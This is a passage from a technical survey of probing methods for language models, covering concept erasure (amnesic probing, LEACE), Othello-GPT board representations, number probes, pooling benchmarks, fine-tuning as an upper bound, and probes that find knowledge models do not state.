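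A probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase starts and ends did only 0.6 and 1.1 points more damage, respectively, than random removal.

Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 28 points more than random removal did, and the errors were the kind one would expect from losing that information. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence BERT replaced *and* with *rotate*. It predicted a noun or verb in 3,982 of the 12,700 cases where the correct answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, up from 200 before the removal. General damage to the vectors would not obviously cause this mistake, so BERT probably uses part of speech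 or something close to it.

The method can also underestimate how much a network uses a property, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still predicted it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently reconstructed much of it from the information that remained.

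### Removing as little as possible

Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the representation, and most of that deletion may be unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if every class has the same average vector, and only then. A linear probe's average score for a class depends only on that class's average vector. With the usual convex loss functions, the spread of examples around that average can't lower the expected loss, so a linear probe can't beat a constant guess when the averages are equal.

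In the example with averages of (2, 1) and (−2, −1), removing the single direction (2, 1) is enough, because both averages then become (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this kind of single projection on gender in word vectors. The projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbors.

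LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, goes further and finds the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector x.

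For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The choice of method also changed which layer seemed to matter most. Removing part of speech with LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, while with the iterative method the damage peaked at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the word wasn't masked, but around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was. Probes usually find part of speech most easily in the lower layers, so the layer where a property is most accessible isn't necessarily where the network depends on it most.

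Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it to every layer at once, which stops later layers from restoring the property in a linear form. *LEACE* reports the results for part of speech in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | Unchanged | Random removal | LEACE | Word frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
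| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. The contrast with random removal supports that, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Pythia 12B ended up worse than a table of word frequencies, and losing part of speech alone shouldn't do that. Some of the damage probably occurs because the layers receive vectors unlike any in training. An older removal method, which also prevents every linear probe from detecting the property, did even more damage (3.16 bits on LLaMA 30B).

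LEACE is still used, for example as the main method in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). That paper also examines SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the representation and the labels for the network's task, because removal can otherwise damage information the task needs.

### Removing the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain how this damage can mislead researchers. They give the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. Removing gender from the representation should not affect the classifier.

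Suppose each person's vector has two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender, and the sign of each number gives the correct label. The four invented people below show what can go wrong.

| Vector (profession, gender) | Distance from a boundary based on gender alone | Distance from a slanted boundary | Vector after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
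| (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |

A gender probe could give the first number no weight and still classify everyone correctly. A slanted boundary, which gives both numbers equal weight, also classifies everyone correctly, and the people nearest to the boundary are farther from it (1.41 instead of 1). Probes that maximize this distance therefore learn the slanted boundary, and under mild conditions so do ordinary linear probes after enough training.

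Removing the slanted direction turns the first two people's vectors into (0, 0). This deletes the information about their professions, so the profession classifier can no longer classify them. Someone using amnesic probing would see the drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

LEACE would avoid this mistake, since the average vectors for the two genders are (0, 2) and (0, −2) and differ only in the second number. But if the first two kinds of people were four times as common as the other two, the averages would be (0.6, 1.4) and (−0.6, −1.4). LEACE would then have to alter the profession number too, because profession would help to predict gender. No method can hide a property from every linear probe while leaving a correlated feature untouched.

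Kumar, Tan and Sharma confirmed the problem on real text with RoBERTa. They trained classifiers on examples in which the property to be removed never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One judged whether two MultiNLI sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as *nobody* and *never*. Iteratively removing negation reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two tasks with tweets, removing the author's gender or race lowered accuracy to below 60%, with chance at 50%.

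Stopping the removal early can leave a classifier more dependent on the property than it was before. In an artificial task, a classifier that had ignored sentence length came to depend on it partway through the procedure.

Removing random directions as a control doesn't guard against this error, because random directions seldom line up with a correlated feature. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing a removal method on a classifier that is known not to use the property. As a different check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT's word-prediction layer and retrained it. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also deleted much other information.

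If accuracy drops after a property is removed from a network's representations, this shows that the network uses the property or something correlated with it. It is easier to interpret a result where accuracy doesn't drop, since removing too much should make a drop more likely. BERT's accuracy did not drop when phrase boundaries were removed from its last layer, so this is one of the firmer results of amnesic probing.

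Similar side effects occur when researchers strengthen a feature instead of deleting it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained sparse autoencoders on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the resulting features responded to only one of these four properties. Yet changing a single feature often affected several properties, so a feature that correlates with only one property can still influence others.

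### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

Researchers can also compare probe results with a model's behavior, without changing the network. If models use the syntax that probes find, we might expect those with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1.

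They measured grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In every pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other contains an error, such as "the girls saw herself". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They took probe scores from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant of it, and a third probe that predicts which word each word attaches to in the parse tree. They then calculated how well each probe's score predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP.

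| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Variant of the structural probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Attachment probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² measures how much of the difference between models the probe score accounts for, with a correction that can make it slightly negative. No probe accounted for more than 5%, and no slope was statistically significant.

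When the researchers looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, the structural probe and its variant predicted performance on only one, the agreement of words like *herself* with the noun they refer to (adjusted R² of 0.27 and 0.36). They did not predict performance on subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend at least as much on syntax. Even the one successful prediction may be a coincidence, because a control probe that had learned only the similarity of word vectors, not syntax, predicted performance on irregular word forms.

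This comparison shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for a grammar test, but the models may still use the syntax that the probes found. If all 32 models encode enough syntax for BLiMP, differences in their probe scores won't predict how well they do on it, even if every model depends on that syntax.

Comparing individual sentences avoids part of this problem. For four difficult test sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the grammatical link that seemed most relevant, such as the link between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success matched the model's on only 40% to 60% of sentences. Either the models often choose correctly without this link, or the probe often misses a link that the models encode.

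### Predicting the representation from the property

A high probe score also says little about how much of a representation a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this with an "encoding probe", which works in the opposite direction from an ordinary one. It is a linear regression that predicts the network's activations from a list of known properties. To find the contribution of one property, they fit the regression again without it:

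contribution = unexplained variance without the property − unexplained variance with all properties

The method puts different properties on one scale and accounts for correlations between them. If part of speech adds nothing to a regression that already includes the word itself, its contribution is zero, no matter how well an ordinary probe can predict it.

The two kinds of probe gave very different results for wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet the sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker did. In a version fine-tuned to recognize speakers, ordinary probes could still identify sounds from the top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to those layers' activations.

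For BERT, the regression used static word vectors and syntactic properties such as part of speech and depth in the parse tree. The word vectors contributed more, but syntax contributed independently in every layer. Word identity, at least as far as static vectors capture it, therefore does not fully account for BERT's syntactic information.

Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational. A property's share of the variance does not measure how much the network uses that property, because a network could base an important decision on one direction that varies very little. Each share also depends on which properties the researchers include and how many numbers they use to describe each one.

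### Swapping activations

Causal abstraction, which swaps activations instead of removing them, can test a more specific prediction. Given "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", a language model should continue with *Anna*. It might do this by recording whether the giver was the first or second person named, then choosing the other one. Researchers take the activations that supposedly record the giver's position from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, and insert them into the run on Anna and Ben. If the model does work this way, its answer should change to *Ben*.

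This requires a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the giver's position. The choice of map reopens the dispute over simple and powerful probes. Sutter and colleagues tried maps of different power on the Pythia models and got their perfect match on random weights with a powerful nonlinear map. Pythia 410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with such a map nearly every swap had the predicted effect at every earlier stage they tested.

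Their proof that such a map exists for almost any network and algorithm helps explain this. It assumes that different inputs have different activations at each layer, and that every answer can be produced by some set of activations there. A powerful map can then identify both sentences from their activations, compute the correct answer after the swap, and output activations that produce it. The map has then learned the algorithm, just as a probe can learn its task from the labels.

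A map that does this may fail on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the success rate was low. Linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely, and became nearly perfect only once Pythia 410M had finished training. But even they sometimes did better than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it too. A researcher therefore has to try the same map on an untrained network and on unfamiliar names before concluding that a network follows an algorithm.

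## Does a failed probe show that the property is missing?

If the probe for grammatical role had failed on "The onion chopped the chef", the premise of Adi and colleagues would suggest that the network's vectors do not usefully encode the role. But a probe can fail on a property that the network does encode. The researcher may have probed the wrong layer or the wrong token, or averaged the signal away over too many tokens. There may be too few examples, or the classifier may be too weak. The labels may divide the cases differently than the network does, which is hard to notice because each label is correct.

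Papadimitriou and colleagues would have missed the roles of unlikely subjects and objects if they had probed only BERT's early layers. In GPT-2, the vector for *onion* can't encode the onion's role because the verb comes later, but a later token's vector may well encode it. Probing every layer separately can still miss information about a phrase if it is spread over several layers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* gives this as a reason for letting its probes combine layers.

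### The Othello board

The best-known case of mismatched labels comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc is flipped. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of the discs around it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, with no rules or picture of a board. After training, it predicted an illegal next move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A version trained without any games from one of the four possible openings had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

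Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for the best one on an untrained network. Even this small advantage overstates how well the linear probe did, because about 47% of the squares held a disc, and a probe that recognized every empty square but guessed the disc colors at random would be wrong on only 23.5%. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

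In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move. The table gives the lowest error in any layer, in percent. The two groups used different test positions, so their figures for the same kind of probe differ somewhat.

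| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4 |

With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the result, with 99.5% accuracy in the upper layers, and found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

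To see why the labels matter so much, suppose the network stores the state of each occupied square as one number, +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Relative label | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine | +1 |
| Black | white | yours | −1 |
| White | black | yours | −1 |
| White | white | mine | +1 |

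A boundary at zero separates "mine" from "yours" perfectly. But black discs are stored as +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and white discs are stored the opposite way, so both colors average zero. A linear probe can't separate two classes with the same average. Adding a second number for whose turn it is doesn't help, because the color is then the exclusive-or of the two numbers, which the linear probe in the earlier example couldn't compute. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe found these two features and learned to combine them.

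The original labels also work if the researcher separates Black's turns from White's. Nanda found that a linear probe for black and white was almost perfect when trained on only one player's turns, and worked reasonably well on the other player's turns with its answers reversed. Nanda's clue was a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, but to the opposite colors on alternate moves.

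Both groups also edited the network's activations to change the color of one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions had an average of 2.72 errors per position. The editing method based on the nonlinear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction reduced it to 0.10. The network therefore uses what the probes found. But the first method's success had also seemed to support a nonlinear representation, so a successful edit doesn't show what form the information takes.

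Li and colleagues tried a stronger probe than a linear one, so they never claimed that the network lacked a representation of the board. Linear probes alone would have given them little evidence that the network tracked colors.

### Numbers on a wave

Researchers made a similar misjudgment about numbers in language models. Earlier linear probes had estimated a number's size from its vector with low accuracy, which suggested that the models make arithmetic mistakes because they represent numbers imprecisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) suspected that the probes were at fault. A linear probe for size uses one direction along which numbers grow, but other studies had found wave-like patterns in number vectors. For example, a number's position on a wave that repeats every ten steps gives its last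 digit, and waves of other lengths can supply the rest of the number.

They built a probe around such waves and tested it on numbers absent from its training data. It recovered numbers almost perfectly from the input vectors of most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried. On the smallest Llama 3 model, it failed on only four of the integers from 0 to 999. The probe scored zero on random vectors and on vectors assigned to the wrong numbers, so it wasn't producing the answers by itself.

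The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little of the wave pattern, yet that model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. It must represent numbers precisely enough to add them, in a form that this probe can't detect or that only appears in later layers.

A probe's failures on individual numbers can still be informative when it works on nearly all the others. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors of the four numbers that the probe misread in the small Llama model to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This small experiment suggests that the probe had found a real defect in those vectors.

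### Too few examples

Even a suitable probe with the right labels can miss a signal that occurs in only a few examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six models for the gender, race, religion and age of people mentioned in sentences. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as *man* or *woman*, AUC was 1.000 for every model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained one, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

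Most of that drop is unavoidable. If a share α of the sentences has a marker, a probe that detects every marker can rank two sentences correctly as long as at least one of them has one. Otherwise it has to guess. Neither has a marker with probability (1 − α)², so the best possible score is

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3, this limit is 0.755. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, no nonlinear probe can beat it either, because the unmarked sentences contain no information about the property.

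When α is small, the formula gives a score of about 0.5 + α. Chance makes the AUC on n test sentences vary with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 sentences. To pass the usual one-sided test, a score has to exceed 0.5 by 1.645 standard deviations, so about 5.5% of the 300 sentences must contain a marker. With fewer, even an ideal probe would fail the test more often than not. In simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times as many marked sentences, because they also have to learn to recognize the marker. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result below this threshold "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

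### When linear and nonlinear probes both fail

Averaging over tokens can weaken a signal in a similar way. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for pooling a passage's token vectors into a single vector, although one rule turned out to duplicate another. The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and covered 17 properties, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long.

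| Pooling rule | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Average each quarter of the passage, then average the four results | 0.780 |
| Average all tokens | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token marks the start of the text, and in these models its vector can't depend on later tokens, so it is the same for every passage. On Llama, a probe for academic tone scored 0.49 using this vector and 1.00 using the average of all tokens. The difference between the top two rules is harder to explain, since averaging four equal quarters is almost the same as averaging the whole passage. Choosing the top rule over the last token mattered more for properties of medium difficulty, where the scores differed by 0.04 to 0.11.

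For five properties, no pooling rule worked. Mean AUC was 0.39 for causation and about 0.41 for hedging, contrast and legal formality, and Agarwal describes the density of negation words as similarly hard. Probes with hidden layers did worse than linear ones, by margins ranging from slight to large. Weighting the tokens by a gradient-based estimate of their importance didn't help. Agarwal concludes that the representations limit the probes' performance and that a better pooling rule wouldn't make much difference.

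The failure of both the linear and nonlinear probes is some evidence that the property is missing. In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe found information that a linear one had missed, which did not happen here. But the two probes here received the same pooled vectors, labels and training examples, so a fault in any of these would affect both.

The scores suggest such a fault. Vectors with no information about a property should give an AUC near 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.03 for a single round of testing, so a score of 0.39 is clearly worse than guessing. All five properties belong to a group of seven for which Agarwal made negative examples by rewriting positive ones without the telltale words, such as *because*. If one of these nearly identical versions is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that picks up on the passage's other wording will tend to give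 the test version the training version's label, which is wrong. Hai and Li kept such pairs together to prevent leaks between training and test data. Split pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the other two properties in the group, frustration and conditionality, scored above 0.7.

Pooling is another likely cause. Removing one *because* from a passage of 400 tokens barely changes the average vector, although the word's own vector almost certainly identifies it. The results show that averages over long passages are a poor place to look for a few connecting words, but don't establish that Llama fails to represent causation.

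### What makes a negative result credible

A failed probe is good evidence only if the experiment would probably have succeeded had the property been accessible. The researcher should try linear and nonlinear probes on all layers, separately and combined, and on both single tokens and averages. Searching the layers takes little effort. When Hai and Li searched the layers of GPT-2 and BERT using partly marked sentences, the last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of eight cases.

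Varying the labels is harder because there is no complete list of alternatives. Training separate probes for different contexts is a useful start, and would have revealed the reversal in Othello-GPT without anyone having to think of the labels "mine" and "yours".

The amount of data should depend on the smallest effect that would matter. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) offer a way to use a small pilot study to estimate how many examples are needed to distinguish two probing set-ups. The variety of examples matters too. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) found that some properties require many kinds of training example because no one kind covers the others.

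The experiment also needs a positive control, a property that the network is known to represent and the same procedure should detect. The control has to be about as hard to find as the property in question. Academic tone affects a whole passage, so a perfect score on it doesn't show that the procedure could detect that the word *because* is missing. Another small change of wording, such as one inserted word, would be a better control.

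The network's behavior is another way to check whether the property is missing. Othello-GPT could hardly have made so few illegal moves without tracking the colors in some form, and OLMo 2 32B could hardly add so well without representing numbers precisely. When a network does well at a task that seems to require the property, a failed probe is more likely due to the probe's limitations than to the property's absence.

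A negative result that meets these conditions can be more informative than a positive one, as Ravichander and colleagues suggest, because a probe can easily succeed on information that the network never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of all attempted probes is strong evidence of absence, though later findings could overturn that conclusion. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the attempts were, since ten classifiers trained on the same badly pooled vectors provide little more evidence than one.

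Even when several kinds of probe fail to find a property, it may still be present. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, removed gender from word representations so that linear classifiers could no longer predict it, but a nonlinear classifier still did so with over 99% accuracy. When they removed the information that one type of nonlinear classifier could use, other types could still predict gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that existing removal methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers and propose one designed to resist them. But researchers can only test such a method with classifiers they have thought of trying.

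In Othello-GPT, the "mine" and "yours" probes become less accurate near the end of a game. At that stage, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network has a shortcut that makes the full board unnecessary or has trouble computing the board. The network may also represent the late-game board in a form that probes could recover only with different labels. Fine-tuning is a more flexible test because the network can change, but no finite set of failed probes can rule out that a better one would succeed.

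## Why would fine-tuning set an upper bound on what a model encodes?

Fine-tuning can carry information up from an earlier layer, collect it from several tokens into one vector, or add a step that computes an exclusive-or. If the network still can't do the task after all this, it seems to lack something that the task needs. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. If the pretrained representations encode what a task needs, some setting of the network's weights and the head solves the task.
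2. If such a setting exists, fine-tuning finds it or one about as good.
3. Fine-tuning did not solve the task.
4. Therefore, the pretrained representations do not encode what the task needs.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3. Premise 1 is easy to prove if "encode" means "make accessible to the head". Premise 2 is a claim about how well training works, and it is not guaranteed to be true.

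### Proving the first premise

Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, θ any setting of the weights that fine-tuning is allowed to choose, and φ the weights of the head. A(θ, φ) is the accuracy of the network and head together, measured over every example the task could supply. The best the head can do on the frozen network is

A_frozen = max A(θ₀, φ), over all φ

and the best that fine-tuning could possibly achieve is

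A_tuned = max A(θ, φ), over all θ and φ

Training is free to leave the weights alone, so θ₀ is one of the settings it may choose. Every combination that competes for the first maximum therefore also competes for the second, and adding more candidates can't lower a maximum:

A_tuned ≥ A_frozen

If ideal fine-tuning gets only 60% of the answers right, no head of the same kind can get more than 60% right on the frozen network. The proof also works when fine-tuning can change only some weights. For example, a low-rank update W + BA leaves W unchanged when B is zero, so the best low-rank update is at least as accurate as the best head alone. Full fine-tuning can make any low-rank change, so its best accuracy is at least as high as that of low-rank updates.

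The proof assumes that the probe and the fine-tuned head are of the same kind and take the same layer as input. The inequality therefore doesn't apply to an apparent exception that Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) report in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. They found that linear probes on a speech model's early layers were slightly more accurate than a version of the model in which they had trained all the layers above. Each probe took an early layer directly as input, while the fine-tuned head took the top layer.

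The argument also assumes that training finds the true optimum. In practice, training stops below A_tuned, and possibly below A_frozen. If A_frozen is 90% and A_tuned is 92%, a badly chosen learning rate might leave the fine-tuned network at 60%. A researcher who took 60% as the upper bound would then be 30 points below A_frozen. Training the head alone as well takes little extra compute, and it would reveal the problem if the head alone scored higher than the fine-tuned network.

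Finally, both accuracies must refer to the same distribution of examples. The weights that work best on one kind of example may do badly on another, so the proof doesn't apply when the test data are unlike the training data.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the result shows only what one kind of head can access. It can't show that the network's vectors lack information about a property, because they almost always determine the whole sentence, and therefore any label that the sentence determines. It also doesn't show that the network doesn't use the property, since a middle layer might use information that no longer reaches the head.

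### How loose the bound can be

Here are invented accuracies for three networks on a task where guessing gives 50%:

| Network | Best head on the frozen network | Best possible fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 92% |
| B | 50% | 92% |
| C | 50% | 52% |

The bound is nearly exact for network A and 42 points too high for network B. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned scores couldn't tell the two apart. Only a low fine-tuned score, like network C's, rules out a high score for the head on the frozen network.

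If fine-tuning may change every weight, it can also reach any setting that the architecture allows. Those settings are the same for BERT, a half-trained BERT and a network of the same shape with random weights, so A_tuned is the same for all three. If ideal full fine-tuning failed, no network of that shape could do the task, whatever its pretraining, which is a much stronger conclusion than researchers usually want to draw. Success would not be evidence about pretraining.

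A real fine-tuning run is informative about the pretrained network only because the training is limited. It starts from the pretrained weights θ₀, usually makes small changes, and sees few examples, so a network that already computes most of what the task needs has an advantage. This conflicts with the proof of the upper bound, which assumes ideal training. Low-rank updates reduce the conflict because they allow only settings that differ from θ₀ in a restricted way, and the best of these settings depends on θ₀.

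### A lower bound on something else

Choi and colleagues derive that any trained classifier, fine-tuned or not, gives a lower bound on mutual information. This does not contradict the upper bound, because the two bounds apply to different quantities.

Choi and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean freezing a network up to some layer and training all the layers above it, together with the head. The trained layers then act as one large probe on the frozen layer. As with any probe, the uncertainty of the label minus the probe's loss can't exceed the information about the label in the frozen layer.

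Suppose a label has one bit of uncertainty. With the upper layers unchanged, the best head has a loss of 0.7 bits, so it extracts 0.3 bits about the label. When the upper layers are trained too, the lowest possible loss is 0.2 bits, so the frozen layer must contain at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the label. The head could not have extracted more than 0.8 bits without training the upper layers. Fine-tuning therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the frozen layer and an upper bound on the information the head alone can extract.

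When training changes all the layers, only the text stays fixed. The lower bound then applies to the information in the text and doesn't measure what the pretrained network specifically encodes.

Choi and colleagues used XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, to identify which of 76 words a recording contained. At the layers where they compared all three methods, fine-tuning gave the highest estimate of information, followed by a probe with a hidden layer and then a linear probe. The linear estimates peaked in the middle of the network and then fell, but the fine-tuning estimates showed that later layers still contained much of the information in a nonlinear form.

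### Food at the end of the maze

Fine-tuning is appealing as a test largely because prompting has weaknesses. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and its training texts contain many mistakes. If a prompt looks carelessly written, the best prediction may be another mistake.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, contains a clear example. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved ones. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code despite the bugs helped only a little.

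In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) concluded that prompting vastly underestimates what models can do. Researchers who want to know whether a mouse can solve a maze put food at the end. Nostalgebraist argues that training a model on a task serves the same purpose, because it leaves no doubt about which output the researchers want, and calls this "ecological evaluation", which "will tend to elicit the capability if it exists at all". If so, a capability that training fails to elicit probably doesn't exist, which is the argument for treating fine-tuning as an upper bound.

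The main example compares BERT-Large with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt. On most tasks it did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller. nostalgebraist thought that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted scores suggested, or making the model 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence.

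A third possibility is that BERT learned part of what it needed from the labeled examples. It usually had many more than GPT-3 did, although some of the benchmark's training sets had only a few hundred. nostalgebraist considered the objection that fine-tuning might create new abilities but doubted that it mattered, because training only the bias terms works about as well as full fine-tuning.

The post describes better evidence that prompts can hide an ability, from an experiment on French-to-English translation by another blogger, janus. When GPT-3 did badly without example translations, it often hadn't attempted a translation and had produced a blank line or more French instead. The examples seem to have helped mainly by making the task clear, since a model can't learn French from a hundred sentences.

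The author wrote the post in July 2021 and published it that November with corrections. One correction concerned the claim that "no one knows" what GPT-3 could do under a better test. A March 2021 paper had already shown that P-tuning, a method that trains the prompt, could make GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, though the author knew of no such result for models as large as GPT-3. Another correction noted early results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, whereas the post had described gradual improvement. Later models have also contradicted the post's forecast that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. The post's argument about how to test a model doesn't depend on that forecast.

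### Knowledge that a model doesn't put into words

If outputs underestimate what a model encodes, a classifier on its activations should sometimes pick the right answer when the model does not. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked roughly 1,700 factual questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If the correct answer from their dataset was missing, they added it.

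They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

To compute K they needed a score for every candidate answer. They took some scores from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer and the probability of saying "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another came from a linear probe that they had trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on other questions. These are Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine:

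| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

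For every model and every type of question, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%.

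The probe's correct training examples were the model's own top answers, so it might have learned to recognize answers that the model was likely to give. That shortcut can't explain those 7.2%, because it would have counted against answers the model almost never generates. But the probe might have used a different shortcut. The wrong candidates came from random sampling, so a probe could reject some of them by preferring well-formed names of real people and companies.

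The size of the gap also depends on the output scores that Gekhman and colleagues chose. Llama's gap was small mainly because prompting it to judge answers worked well, and a better prompt might shrink the gap for the other models too.

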